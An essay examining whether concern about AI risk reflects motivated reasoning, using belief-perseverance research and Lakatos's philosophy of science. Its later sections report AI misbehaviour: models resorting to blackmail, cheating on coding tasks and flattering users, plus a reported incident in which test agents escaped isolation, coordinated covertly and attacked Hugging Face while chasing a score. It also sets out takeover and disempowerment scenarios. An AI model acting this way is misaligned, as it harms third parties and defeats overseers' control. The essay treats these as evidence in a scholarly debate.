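Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* (2007) is about conclusions chosen in advance. Two sealed boxes, A and B, are up for auction, and one of them contains a diamond. Some signs, such as a blue stamp, are more common on boxes with diamonds. A clever arguer offers his services to both owners, and the owner of box B pays more. The arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper. He fills the space above with every sign that favours box B and leaves out every sign that favours box A.

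In Yudkowsky's example, the arguer writes the bottom line, that box B contains the diamond, because box B's owner outbid the other owner. If bids have nothing to do with contents, box B has the diamond in half of such cases. If owners of diamonds tend to bid more, it might be 60 per cent. Nothing the arguer adds above the line can change that probability. A curious inquirer first lists and weighs the signs on both boxes, then writes that box B has an 85 per cent chance of containing the diamond. With different signs she would have written a different number, so her bottom line is evidence about the boxes.

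The arguer's individual points can still be informative, because the stamp on box B really is blue. Suppose there are ten independent signs to check on box B. Each has a 70 per cent chance of being favourable if the diamond is inside and a 30 per cent chance if it is not, and the arguer mentions every favourable sign he finds. If he mentions three, a naive listener hears three reasons to buy, but a listener who knows his methods infers that the other seven signs were unfavourable. If she started at even odds, she should now think the box is about 30 times as likely to be empty as to hold the diamond.

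A critic might suspect that the AI risk community settled on its cause early, perhaps on first reading *Superintelligence*, and has since adopted whatever reasons were available. If so, the community's endorsement of a newer argument adds no evidence beyond its original judgement. The critic can still assess the argument itself, but should also ask which considerations its proponents left out.

*Against the Bottom Line*, a reply to Yudkowsky's essay, points out that everyone gets a candidate conclusion from somewhere, and that what matters is how good the method for getting it was. A driver might decide whether to repair his squealing brakes by consulting the car's manual or a Ouija board. If he used the manual, thinking of his other reasons afterwards does no harm.

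This defence works better for the early advocates Wei Dai describes, who feared competition among AI systems as well as a runaway machine and so had more than one reason for their conclusion. Someone who became concerned only because of the classic argument, and who now rejects it, can't defend her original method so easily. She needs to find the newer arguments convincing on their merits.

Yudkowsky intended the essay as a caution about one's own thinking. Anyone who wants to keep their beliefs can dismiss an opponent as a clever arguer, but even the cleverest arguer may say something true, such as that the sun is shining.

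### One option that always comes out best

Lewis (2016), in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, imagines a conversation about charity. Oliver has argued that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor says she mainly cares about human welfare. Oliver replies that donating to the opera is best for human welfare too.

It would be quite a coincidence if the same charity came out best on two different standards. If someone scored 100 charities on both and the scores were unrelated, the winner on one would also win on the other only one time in a hundred. Usually the scores are somewhat related, just as people who run fast also tend to throw far because both depend on general fitness. But the fastest runner is rarely the best thrower. Elite athletes train for one event at the expense of the other. Even without that trade-off, many people run nearly as fast as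 the champion, and one of them will probably be better at whatever else throwing requires.

Lewis wrote that it is less surprising for one option to be best by two standards when there are few options, the standards are closely related, or a few options are far better than the rest. He thought choices between charities seldom meet these conditions well enough.

Lewis's main target was people in effective altruism who become convinced that the far future matters most and then conclude that the best way to improve it is the poverty or animal charity they already supported. They point out that the charity has some good long-term effects and that working on the far future directly is speculative. They stop there, without showing that the charity's long-term effects are any less speculative or that it beats other indirect ways of helping. Lewis took this as a sign of "motivated stopping". He admitted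 making such arguments for global poverty himself, and doubted that his decision to stay in medicine rested on its merits.

He gave no good examples from work on the far future, a category that usually includes AI risk. He thought this was probably due to his own bias, or to these causes being so obscure that fewer people had had a chance to make the mistake.

Oliver's case differs from that of AI risk because Oliver has one option and two aims, while people who worry about AI mostly have one aim, a good long-term future, and have changed their account of how AI threatens it. Lewis's statistics still apply, since a problem that ranks first if AI makes a sudden jump need not rank first if AI improves steadily. If there were 20 problems to compare and their rankings under the two accounts were unrelated, AI would come first again only 5 per cent of the time.

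The rankings are probably substantially related, though, because AI is a powerful and general technology. If AI systems can eventually do most of what people do, including research, policing, persuasion and fighting, then many different dangers follow from that one fact. Someone who first worried about runaway self-improvement and later about AI-assisted coups has found two consequences of the same cause. Lewis would not be surprised if the best runner at 100 metres were also the best at 200. But a campaigner who opposes a reservoir first because the dam might burst, and then because of a rare newt, can't defend the shift this way, because the two objections have no common cause.

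Lewis also found convergence much less suspicious when the claim is modest. A vegan diet could be best for animals and generally good for health and the environment, but it is unlikely to be best for animals, health, the environment and taste all at once. The main claim about AI risk, that it is among the most important problems, is fairly modest. If that means the top three of the 20, AI would stay there by chance 15 per cent of the time, even before allowing for a common cause.

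Still, the common cause explains only why AI would matter under every rationale. Someone who ranks AI as a high priority must also show, separately for each danger, that early work would give the kind of leverage Garfinkel asked for. It would be motivated stopping to argue carefully that research could prevent a misaligned superintelligence, then assume that it could also prevent a great-power war.

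### Explanations that survive their evidence

People can keep a belief after losing the evidence for it, even when they have no stake in it. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) demonstrated this in two experiments with 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of their sensitivity to other people. The experimenters told some that they had succeeded and others that they had failed, but later admitted that they had assigned these results in advance and at random.

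The participants understood this, but those who had "succeeded" still rated their ability higher than those who had "failed" did, and expected to do better in future. In the second experiment, observers who had watched both the test and the debriefing also kept their false impressions of the participants, so vanity can't be the whole explanation. Ross and colleagues reported that when the experimenters also described how first impressions persist, the debriefing did generally remove the participants' mistaken views of themselves.

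Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, then tested whether beliefs about how the world works persist in the same way. Most of the 70 Stanford undergraduates in the study read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, along with each man's answers to a test of his willingness to take risks. Half of these students read that the successful man was the risk-taker, and the other half read that he was the cautious one. The students wrote an explanation of the pattern, and two-thirds of them then learned that the experimenters had made up the evidence.

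Students estimated how much more often successful firefighters would choose the risky option on new questions. Among students who never learned of the deception, those who had read about a successful risk-taker said 41.8 percentage points more often, and those who had read about a successful cautious man said 10.9 points less often. Among students who learned that the two people they had read about were invented, the figures were 31.7 points more and 5.5 points less, so the gap between the groups was still about 70 per cent as large.

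In a second experiment, with 60 students, Anderson and colleagues tested whether writing an explanation made a difference. The table gives the results on the same measure, where a positive number means that students expected successful firefighters to take more risks.

| Group | Read about a successful risk-taker | Read about a successful cautious man | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never told that the cases were invented | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
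| Wrote an explanation, then told | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| Wrote no explanation, then told | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

About 84 per cent of the gap remained among students who had written an explanation, and about 45 per cent among those who had not. Each figure in the table is an average of only ten people, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the difference is large.

Anderson and colleagues thought that an explanation becomes independent of the evidence that prompted it. Once a student has pictured a brave firefighter running into a burning building while a timid one stands by, the picture keeps the theory plausible even without that evidence. One student told the experimenters that their study would fail because they would never convince anybody of the opposite theory, which other students had already come to believe.

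Anderson and colleagues didn't think it was always irrational to keep a belief that began with bad evidence. Bad evidence may prompt someone to notice a real mechanism, or to remember good evidence she had overlooked. But risk-taking can't both help and hinder firefighters overall, so at least some of the students kept a belief they should have dropped.

Later research suggests that the effect is often small. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. On average, misinformation kept some influence after a correction, but the correlation was only −0.05 and barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). Researchers still disagree about how well corrections work. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defended their finding that attempts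 to debunk false claims about science fail on average. Their critics had reached the opposite conclusion.

Some individual studies also found that debriefing worked well. In *Unringing the bell*, researchers led participants to believe in an event that never happened. Before the debriefing, 52 per cent believed in it, compared with 6.8 per cent immediately afterwards and 8 per cent of those who answered a follow-up three days later. In *Debriefing works*, a week after being debriefed about fake news stories they had seen, participants found those stories less believable than fake stories they had never seen.

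AI risk differs from all these experiments in that nobody invented the classic argument to deceive its readers. Those readers encountered criticisms of the argument, some of them disputed, and over the same years learned a great deal about real AI systems. A reader who stayed concerned may have had good reasons, whereas the students had been told that their evidence was worthless.

The effect of explaining does carry over. Someone who has spent months writing a detailed story of how AI could take over the world has done what the students did, at much greater length. The explicit scenarios Ngo requested therefore give critics something to test, but may also make their writers harder to persuade. A writer can guard against this by explaining the opposite outcome just as carefully. Anderson and colleagues suggested this remedy, and according to *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance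 bias after the retraction of misinformation*, later studies found that it helps.

Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well when a credible source made the original claim, when people have heard it repeatedly, and when the correction comes late. All three conditions held for many readers of an Oxford philosopher's book whose main critics became widely known only years later. But corrections work better when they fit the audience's worldview, and many of the book's critics were colleagues who also wanted more work on AI safety.

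### Pressures on people who worry about AI

In his London talk, Garfinkel listed several reasons the effective altruism community might favour AI regardless of the arguments. AI is more fun to talk about than most causes. It is also a surprising, contrarian answer to the question of what matters most, and interest in it had become part of the community's culture.

Garfinkel would have worried less about this if outsiders could be relied on to correct mistakes. But detailed criticism from experts was scarce, and non-experts were afraid of sounding ignorant. The community would not learn of its mistakes from events either, since nobody can check today whether they have improved the far future.

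Some people also have a financial motive to conclude that AI risk is large. A researcher whose salary comes from an AI safety grant could lose that funding if she persuades her funder that the risk is small, and so could an organisation that has hired staff to work on it. The existence of this motive doesn't show that it has changed anyone's mind.

Linch Zhang, a member of the effective altruism community, has argued that motivated reasoning is a problem throughout the movement. As far as he knew, organisations that estimated the cost-effectiveness of their own work rarely if ever got a negative answer. He also thought selection made the problem worse, because people who already believe in a project are the most likely to write the case for it.

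An employee of Open Philanthropy replied that this had not been his experience. Whenever he looked into a project on AI, he concluded that it was nearly as likely to do harm as good, and he ended up funding mostly research and training. Another reader mentioned the Center for Applied Rationality, which found that its early teaching on probability had little effect and dropped much of it. Zhang guessed that Open Philanthropy did better than most because its staff had less pride at stake in particular projects. He also accepted that his own examples were selected. He claimed to have strong evidence only that some motivated reasoning occurs in the movement, and thought it possible but unproven that such reasoning is common. A year later he added that he had treated the movement as a single body, when a small core makes most of the important decisions and had produced few of the analyses he criticised.

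The reply about AI projects is less reassuring than it seems, because a funder can hold each project within a cause to a high standard and never ask whether the cause deserves its rank. If nearly every proposal looks as likely to do harm as good, that is a reason to ask whether more work on the problem is worthwhile, or at least whether anyone yet knows how to do it.

People sometimes report such biases in themselves. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a mathematician and computer scientist described giving up the idea of a career in AI safety after deciding that biased thinking had caused most of their belief in AI risk. The writer was already in an enjoyable, well-paid and respected field that lacked only cosmic significance. Existential risk offered that significance, which made the situation, in the writer's words, "fertile ground for motivated reasoning".

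The same writer also blamed two mistakes unrelated to motives. The first was the choice of words. Calling a car "self-driving" rather than "pre-driven" suggests a mind with good intentions instead of a set of rules that its makers wrote. The writer had found no argument for AI risk that stayed convincing after this kind of rewording. The second mistake was expressing probabilities as percentages, which makes it feel absurd to give anything a chance with 30 zeros after the decimal point. The writer thought there was a good argument that work on AI safety has less than a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of being effective, but called the attempt to defend this figure very rough.

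This is good evidence that the pressures affected one person, but much weaker evidence that AI risk is small. Redescribing a chess program as a fitted mathematical function doesn't make it easier to beat, and a probability of 1 in 10⁵⁰ requires far more certainty than an argument about word choice can justify. Several readers asked for the writer's arguments about AI itself, which the post had not given.

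### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Even if most people who worry about AI do so partly because it makes their work feel important, AI could still be dangerous. Lewis makes the same point about Oliver, who could be biased and still be right. Inferring that a belief is false from how someone acquired it is the genetic fallacy.

Bias still matters. Lewis imagines a friendly Christian apologist who argues that the evidence favours the existence of God. Even a listener she persuades should allow for the likelihood that she has chosen evidence on one side. It is hard to say how much to allow, and a listener who dismisses everyone he thinks biased will end up hearing only people who agree with him. Lewis therefore recommends that Eleanor usually keep talking to Oliver. She might be wrong about his bias, and even a biased person can know something useful.

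In philosophy, a debunking argument is an attempt to undermine a belief by explaining its origin. G. A. Cohen gave a well-known example. He accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth that was popular at Oxford, where he had studied, but unpopular at Harvard, and he suspected that he would have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard. Roger White doubts that discovering such an influence gives much reason to doubt a belief by itself. Often the real reason for doubt is something else, such as disagreement among equally capable people. Katia Vavova holds that a person should lose confidence if the discovery gives her good independent reason to think she is mistaken. Lacking independent proof of her reliability isn't enough, since nobody can prove that all their ways of thinking are reliable without using some of them.

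By Vavova's standard, learning that AI is fun to talk about is little reason to think people exaggerate the danger, since some enjoyable topics are important. Evidence that people who enjoy a topic consistently overrate its dangers would be a better reason, as would learning that someone had ignored objections she knew to be good.

Debunking arguments can also apply to people who think AI is safe. Most people would prefer not to believe that a technology might kill them. A company that sells AI systems profits if customers and regulators think they are safe, and an AI researcher may not want to see her life's work as a threat. On LessWrong, a critic of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suspected that motivated cognition partly explained his reasoning about the risks. If a motive were enough to discredit a belief, we would have to dismiss nearly everyone's opinion about AI.

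A developer may have billions of dollars at stake, while a researcher worried about AI has only a salary and a circle of friends. But social motives can distort thinking as much as money does, and comparing incentives can't establish how dangerous AI is.

### A dispute about Matthew Barnett

A dispute on LessWrong shows how hard it is to apply these ideas to one person. In 2023 Matthew Barnett described how he thought AI was most likely to end badly. In his scenario, AI systems improve gradually and take over most work, and their share of economic output rises from 10 per cent to nearly all within one to ten years. People retire and hand over real power while keeping their titles. At first almost all the AI systems are content with this, but their values drift, and eventually they stop listening to people. The result is "human disempowerment or extinction". Barnett called this somewhat likely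 and very bad, and said he wasn't sure what to do about it.

By 2025 Barnett was arguing for faster AI development. A critic who compared his two positions found that his forecast was much the same, but he had gone from alarm at the outcome to arguing that people should welcome it and hurry it along. The critic added that in 2023 Barnett had thought the bad outcome avoidable, because people could use AI to foresee it and ask how to prevent it. His later case for inevitability left this out. The critic cited the shift as an example of clever people finding justifications for doing harm, but admitted to having missed many of Barnett's posts in between.

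Barnett replied that his views had changed on a variety of questions, but less than the critic inferred. He still largely agreed with the 2023 comment but thought he had worded it badly. He said he should have distinguished between AI systems seizing power by force and people willingly transferring power to them through legal and economic processes. He said he had always objected mainly to the first, and he thought the second would probably be good, or at least neutral. He supported faster development because medical advances could save billions of lives, and he doubted that a pause would make a violent takeover much less likely.

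The 2023 comment partly supports each side. In most steps of its scenario, people hand over power peacefully, as Barnett said. But the AI systems then stop obeying, extinction is one possible result, and he called the whole scenario very bad. He may already have had his distinction between violent and peaceful disempowerment in mind, but he did not draw it in that comment.

Other readers tested the new position by asking about harms in which nobody breaks the law, such as AI systems buying farmland for other uses until people starved. Barnett said he would consider mass destitution and death bad whether people or AI caused them, but he thought they were unlikely because automation would create enough wealth to support everyone through welfare, investments, family or charity. A reader replied that people no longer needed as workers might lose the bargaining power to claim a share of that wealth.

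These questions were more productive than the accusation about motives because they showed what Barnett would still count as a disaster. They also showed that the disagreement depended on whether people would keep enough political and economic power to avoid one. People can investigate that question regardless of what led Barnett to his answer.

Garfinkel worried that people would keep the same priority while their account of the future changed. Barnett's case reverses this pattern, since his critic accused him of keeping his account of the future while changing his view of whether that future was good. In both cases, an outside observer may not be able to tell an honest change of mind from a convenient one.

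### How to tell bias from learning

A person whose belief depends on her reasons should become less confident when an important one fails, even if she later finds another and her confidence recovers. If her confidence never moves, and she always finds a new argument as soon as an old one fails, her belief probably doesn't depend on the arguments. Garfinkel passes this test, since his estimate fell about tenfold when he lost faith in the classic argument.

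People who have learned something can usually say what they got wrong. Ngo rewrote his warning when Wei Dai objected to it, and Garfinkel said publicly that something had gone wrong with the community's reasoning. Such statements are informative because people lose some credibility by making them. The absence of such statements is less informative. In a survey across scientific disciplines, Rohrer and colleagues (2021) found that researchers lose confidence in their own findings surprisingly often but rarely say so publicly. Researchers in a field with few public retractions may therefore have many private doubts.

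A person can also say in advance what would make her give up her view. One reader of Adamczewski's document came close to this when describing people who prepare for an unlikely jump in capability but would turn to other problems if its probability fell much further. A number would make such a statement more useful, because other people can remember a commitment like "I will change careers if I come to think the risk is below 1 in 1,000." Without a number, she can always decide afterwards that the remaining risk is just large enough to justify continuing. Developers could make the same kind of commitment about what would persuade them that their systems are too dangerous to release.

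Lewis suggested ways to tell inside knowledge from inside bias across a group. One is to compare people who encountered the same ideas in different orders. If those who heard the classic argument first rate the risk of AI-assisted war much higher than those who studied war first and AI second, at least one group's starting point is affecting its judgement. Another is to see whether well-informed people tend to move towards a cause or away from it. Lewis warned that this can mislead, because a well-known cause will lose more people to an obscure one than it gains from it, even if the obscure cause has worse arguments.

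Asking people who left AI safety about their reasons could help test for motivated reasoning. The mathematician who gave up on the field shows that at least one person could examine their own motives and leave, but one case can't show whether most people in the same position would. It would help to ask everyone who left over a given period which argument had stopped convincing them, and to ask those who stayed the same question. If both groups had lost faith in the same argument, a follow-up could ask those who stayed what they had relied on instead, and whether they had believed it before the first argument stopped convincing them.

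## Whether the argument was refined or rescued: the research-programme test

Nobody has run the surveys that would show why people in AI safety changed their reasons. But a critic can still look at the arguments in the order they appeared and check whether each change exposed the argument to a new test or only protected it from an old one. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) worked out a way to make this distinction for scientific theories.

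### How Lakatos judged theories that change

Lakatos was trying to improve on Karl Popper, who held that scientists should give up a theory once observation contradicts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives two cases in which good scientists kept a theory despite contrary observations. Astronomers knew for decades that Newton's mechanics gave a slightly wrong orbit for Mercury, but they kept the theory until Einstein offered a better one. Copernicus's theory implied that nearby stars should shift against distant ones as the Earth goes round the sun. Nobody detected a shift until 1838, almost three centuries after his book, and by then astronomers had long accepted that the Earth moves.

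Lakatos thought the astronomers were right to persist both times. He therefore judged whole series of theories, which he called research programmes. The theories in a programme share a "hard core" of claims that its supporters have decided to keep, surrounded by a "protective belt" of assumptions they are willing to change. Newton's hard core was his three laws of motion and his law of gravitation. An astronomer can't work out where to look for Mars tonight from these laws alone. She also needs the positions, masses and speeds of the planets, which belong to the belt.

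A failed prediction shows that something in the core or the belt is wrong, but not which part. Scientists usually blame the belt. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, worked out where that planet must be, and found Neptune. They also proposed an unknown planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but never found one.

A determined person can save any claim by adjusting the belt of assumptions around it, so Lakatos required each revision to predict something that neither the earlier versions nor any rival predicted, and some of these predictions to come true. He called a programme progressive if it met both conditions, and degenerating if its revisions predicted nothing new or their new predictions kept failing. Newton's programme was progressive. Edmond Halley used it to predict the return of a comet, which came back on schedule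 after his death. Lakatos's example of a degenerating programme was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that workers would grow poorer, that the first socialist revolution would break out in the most industrialised society, and that socialist countries would have no conflicts of interest. All three predictions failed. Marxists explained each failure afterwards, but Lakatos thought their explanations never led to a successful new prediction.

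Lakatos later accepted an amendment from his colleague Elie Zahar that allowed some known facts to count as new. Einstein's theory gave the right orbit for Mercury, and people generally counted this in its favour, but the orbit was already known and so did not qualify as a new fact under the original rule. Under Zahar's rule, a known fact also counts if no rival predicts it and nobody designed the hard core to explain it. By the same rule, someone who builds an argument for AI risk around the behaviour of present-day chatbots can't claim credit for predicting that behaviour.

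### A thesis that outlived its mechanism

The thesis of continental drift was true even though the explanation behind it failed. Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had moved apart. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* describes his evidence. Africa and South America have similar coastlines and rock sequences, and they share many fossils up to a certain age. There were also signs that ice had covered parts of South Africa, Brazil, India and Australia when the northern hemisphere was tropical, which is hard to explain if the continents have never moved.

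Wegener also had to explain what moved the continents. He thought they ploughed through the ocean floor, driven by tidal forces and by a force pushing them away from the poles. Critics replied that both forces were much too weak, and most geologists rejected his theory.

Frankel (1978), in *Arthur Holmes and Continental Drift*, describes the next step in Lakatos's terms. In 1928 the geologist Arthur Holmes replaced part of the theory's protective belt by suggesting that currents deep inside the Earth carry the continents along. Frankel considers a replacement good if it answers the objection it was made for and also suggests new research. Holmes was wrong about the details, since he thought the currents stretched the existing sea floor, but he was the first supporter of drift to offer a plausible alternative to Wegener's forces. *The career of continental drift theory* (Frankel, 1979) applies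 the same analysis to the whole rise of the theory.

Holmes persuaded few people, and drift had hardly any followers in the 1940s. In 1960 Harry Hess proposed that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards, taking the continents with it. Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews, and independently Lawrence Morley, saw a way to test this. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, and rock preserves the direction of the field when it cools. Surveys had already found magnetic stripes on the ocean floor. If Hess was right, the stripes on one side of a ridge should mirror those on the other. In 1966 Walter Pitman presented measurements from a Pacific ridge that showed this symmetry, and within about a year most American geologists had changed their minds.

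Supporters of drift thus replaced the mechanism twice and were right to keep the thesis. Wegener's rocks and fossils were evidence that the continents had moved, whatever had moved them, so that evidence still held when his forces failed and Holmes's currents replaced them. Nobody has comparable evidence of an AI catastrophe, because none has happened. People infer the danger from the mechanisms that might cause it, such as a sudden jump in AI capability or Christiano's gradual loss of control, so when a mechanism fails, the conclusion loses some of its support.

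### What the hard core might be

Applying Lakatos's test to AI risk requires identifying the claims that people concerned about it won't give up. In 2020 Sammy Martin, who had listened to Garfinkel's 80,000 Hours interview, asked him whether the old arguments had an "intuitive core" that was correct. Garfinkel suggested, roughly, that if people build AI systems broadly more powerful than themselves, and the systems' goals diverge from theirs, the result would be bad because people couldn't stop the systems from doing things they don't want. It might also be hard, he suggested, to ensure that no system's goal differs from theirs in some subtle but extremely important way. He thought that the classic argument and *What failure looks like* share this core, and that a sudden jump is not part of it.

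He also offered a simpler version. AI systems already have safety problems, the harm they cause should grow as the systems gain power and responsibility, and the worst failures may be very hard to avoid. Martin said the computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to put the case this way.

Garfinkel wasn't sure that anyone could turn the core into a rigorous argument. He added that he would probably still feel there was something to the intuition even if the newer arguments had major problems. People treat the hard core of a research programme the same way. This is a reason for caution, because an intuition that people would keep even if every argument built on it failed doesn't depend on those arguments.

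Like Newton's laws, this core implies almost nothing observable on its own. Few people would deny that a more powerful system with conflicting goals would be hard to stop. People disagree about whether anyone will build a system that powerful, whether its goals will conflict with people's, and whether anyone will notice in time. Those claims are in the protective belt, so any test has to target them.

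The boundary between core and belt is open to dispute. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) still includes an intelligence explosion among the steps by which a system with the wrong goals could cause human extinction. A critic who takes this version as standard could object that anyone who drops the explosion has changed the core and not just the belt.

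Martin and Garfinkel largely agreed about the core of the argument but disagreed about how serious the early mistake had been. Martin thought that the orthogonality thesis, the instrumental convergence thesis and the expectation of eventual fast progress were all correct, and that every argument for AI risk needs them. He thought early writers had applied abstract arguments too literally, as if fast progress had to arrive suddenly and in one particular system, and that their arguments also needed further premises about how engineers build AI. He compared the arguments to a young science in which researchers start with a vague picture and fill in the details. On this view, the newer arguments should raise people's confidence that the early writers got the basics right.

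Garfinkel agreed that the two theses are correct as usually stated, but he objected that many writers had treated them as nearly sufficient to establish a high level of risk. He also thought the claims about speed might be false, not just insufficient. Economists disagree about whether growth will ever become much faster, and the classic argument requires more than fast growth. When Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson, both assumed that growth would speed up a great deal, and they argued about how sudden, extreme and localised the change would be. If a sudden and localised change is unlikely, the classic argument had a mistaken premise, and adding premises doesn't correct it.

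Garfinkel's reading fits Yudkowsky better, because Yudkowsky defended the sudden, local version against an opponent who had already accepted the fast version. Martin's reading is more plausible for Bostrom, who argued mainly about speed. Lakatos would have allowed either kind of repair, as long as the repaired argument then led to a prediction.

In a 2020 discussion on LessWrong, Matthew Barnett, who later came to favour faster AI development, proposed another way to judge the changes. If the old arguments had worked, he would expect the new ones to refine them, but many seemed very new. He counted Hubinger and colleagues' account of goals acquired in training as a refinement because it divides the alignment problem into two levels, choosing the right target for training and getting a system that pursues it. He saw less continuity in Christiano's story about institutions that pursue whatever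 they can measure, which he couldn't map onto Bostrom's book. Another reader replied that the two levels are separate problems, since engineers can fail at either one alone, and that new problems aren't evidence against the ones Bostrom discussed.

The programme has a different boundary under Garfinkel's core. Both of Christiano's stories involve AI systems whose goals diverge from people's, so both belong to the same programme as the classic argument. Misuse, great-power war and AI-assisted coups fall outside it, because in those cases the AI may do exactly what its owner asks. Someone who has given up the classic argument and now worries mainly about coups has moved to a different programme.

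Lakatos thought people could reasonably end up solving a different problem from the one they started with, provided the new problem was more interesting and important. His example of a change for the worse was the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who set out to show how facts support scientific theories and ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. A permanent dictatorship is a serious problem, but a person who changes programmes to address it has to make the new case from the beginning, and can't count successful predictions about misaligned AI in its favour.

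### The record of predictions

Dropping the assumption that AI would advance in a sudden jump made the case for AI risk easier to test. If progress is gradual, some of the weaker systems should misbehave where people can see it. The table lists this claim and three others that the newer arguments make or retain. The last column is included because, for Lakatos, a successful prediction favours a research programme only over rivals that did not make the same prediction.

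| Claim | What should happen before any catastrophe | Who would be surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Capability rises without a sudden jump | Broad measures of capability improve steadily | People who expect one system to leap ahead of the rest |
| Weaker systems can have wrong goals too | Some misbehave in ways that people notice | People who expect AI to remain a passive tool |
| Systems acquire goals in training that engineers did not choose | Unwanted behaviour appears well beyond the tasks used in training | People who expect systems to learn just what engineers train them to do |
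| Dangerous systems pursue their goals persistently | The mistakes of more capable systems become more consistent | People who expect failures to look like ordinary accidents |

On the third claim, *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) reported that training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Hubinger and colleagues had warned about broadly this sort of thing in 2019. But Betley and colleagues presented the result as surprising, and the earlier theory allowed for many kinds of unintended behaviour without singling out this one, so it is hard to credit the theory with having predicted the result.

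Critics and supporters also disagree about what kind of motives such failures reveal. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that training gives AI systems strange drives that only partly coincide with being helpful. The book's online appendix gives examples such as models that resorted to blackmail, cheated on coding tasks or flattered users excessively. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied that people do all of these things too, so the examples fit human-like drives better than alien ones. They added that such behaviour is rare. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum answered that goals need not be alien to be dangerous, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims could also be a disaster. This reply defends the conclusion that AI is dangerous, but it gives up the claim that the examples were supposed to confirm, that training produces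 strange drives.

The most serious visible failure so far came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, published its investigation in August. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

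This result should surprise anyone who expected AI systems to remain passive tools. It also resembles Christiano's two stories, since many systems failed together and seemed to be pursuing a score. It is much weaker evidence against Garfinkel, who also expected less capable systems to show problems and thought the warning would make catastrophe less likely. Barnett had made the same point in 2020. He said he could name a smaller version of any existential danger from AI that would appear in less powerful systems, and that a minor disaster would teach people to take more care.

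Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pessimist who feared a gradual loss of control had given a 90 per cent chance to at least one serious failure of this kind by 2026, an optimist like Garfinkel 85 per cent, and someone who thought of AI as a passive tool 20 per cent. The failure then supports the pessimist's view over the passive-tool view by a factor of 4.5, but over the optimist's by a factor of only about 1.06. Evidence about what happens after a failure would better distinguish the pessimist's view from the optimist's. It would support the optimist's if repairs made in one generation of systems usually hold in the next, more capable one, and the pessimist's if the same kinds of failure keep coming back in more serious forms.

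Evidence on the last claim in the table is less favourable to the worried side. An AI system that took over the world would probably have to pursue its aims steadily for a long time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele et al., 2026) reports that AI models' errors generally became more erratic the longer the models reasoned, and that larger models were not reliably more coherent than smaller ones. An erratic system can still do great harm, but the harm would look more like an industrial accident than a conspiracy. The Hugging Face incident points the other way, because hundreds of agents worked towards a common end. A believer can also say that future systems will be more coherent. They may be, but unless she says roughly when, no finding about present systems can ever count against her.

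Progress has been fairly smooth so far. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index of AI capability. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it reported that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. In September 2026 it put the rate at 14 points a year. So there was one marked acceleration, followed by two years at a roughly constant pace, as people who no longer predict a sudden jump would expect. But an index that averages many tests can hide a leap in one ability. And Bostrom expected the greatest acceleration only once AI systems were doing most of the work of improving AI. He said so in advance, so his supporters aren't making an excuse when they repeat it, but it means the decisive test of his view is still to come.

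In 2023 people in the field argued about whether one early prediction had failed. Barnett's post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* pointed out that GPT-4 could judge quite well which outcomes people would consider good or bad. Yudkowsky's institute had seemed to think it would be very difficult to specify human values in a form a machine could use, and Barnett thought it should admit that this part of the problem had turned out easier than expected. Yudkowsky and others replied that Barnett had misread them, because they had always expected an advanced AI to understand human values and worried that it would not care about them. Barnett answered that people now had a usable way to write human values down, which the early writers had treated as a major obstacle, and that he had never accused them of predicting that AI would fail to understand those values.

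The written record supports the reply in part. Bostrom's 2014 book describes an AI that may understand perfectly well that its programmers meant something else and still pursue the goal they gave it, so the distinction between knowing and caring predates GPT-4. But early writers also heavily stressed how complicated human values are. Garfinkel doubted in 2018 that this complexity was an obvious obstacle, and on that point the critics did better. What remains of the claim can be tested. If AI systems know what people want without caring about it, some of them should do things that they can correctly describe, when asked, as contrary to their users' wishes.

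### The charge that nothing could refute it

Several critics have complained that the case for AI risk can't be tested against evidence. The philosopher David Thorstad says that people who study existential risks tend to move from dangers scientists can measure to dangers that are hard to check, such as AI. He calls this "regression to the inscrutable" and holds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Garfinkel had noticed a similar pattern and thought it could arise without bias. But even if people's attention shifted for innocent reasons, that doesn't show that the dangers they can't measure are large.

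Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize and have an interest in the outcome, made the charge at length. They complained that Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on parables and on an analogy between training and evolution, and makes no testable predictions about systems weaker than a superintelligence. They also rejected the analogy, because natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which contain nothing of what the animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly. They considered human learning a closer parallel. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest, for example, will very probably condemn it too.

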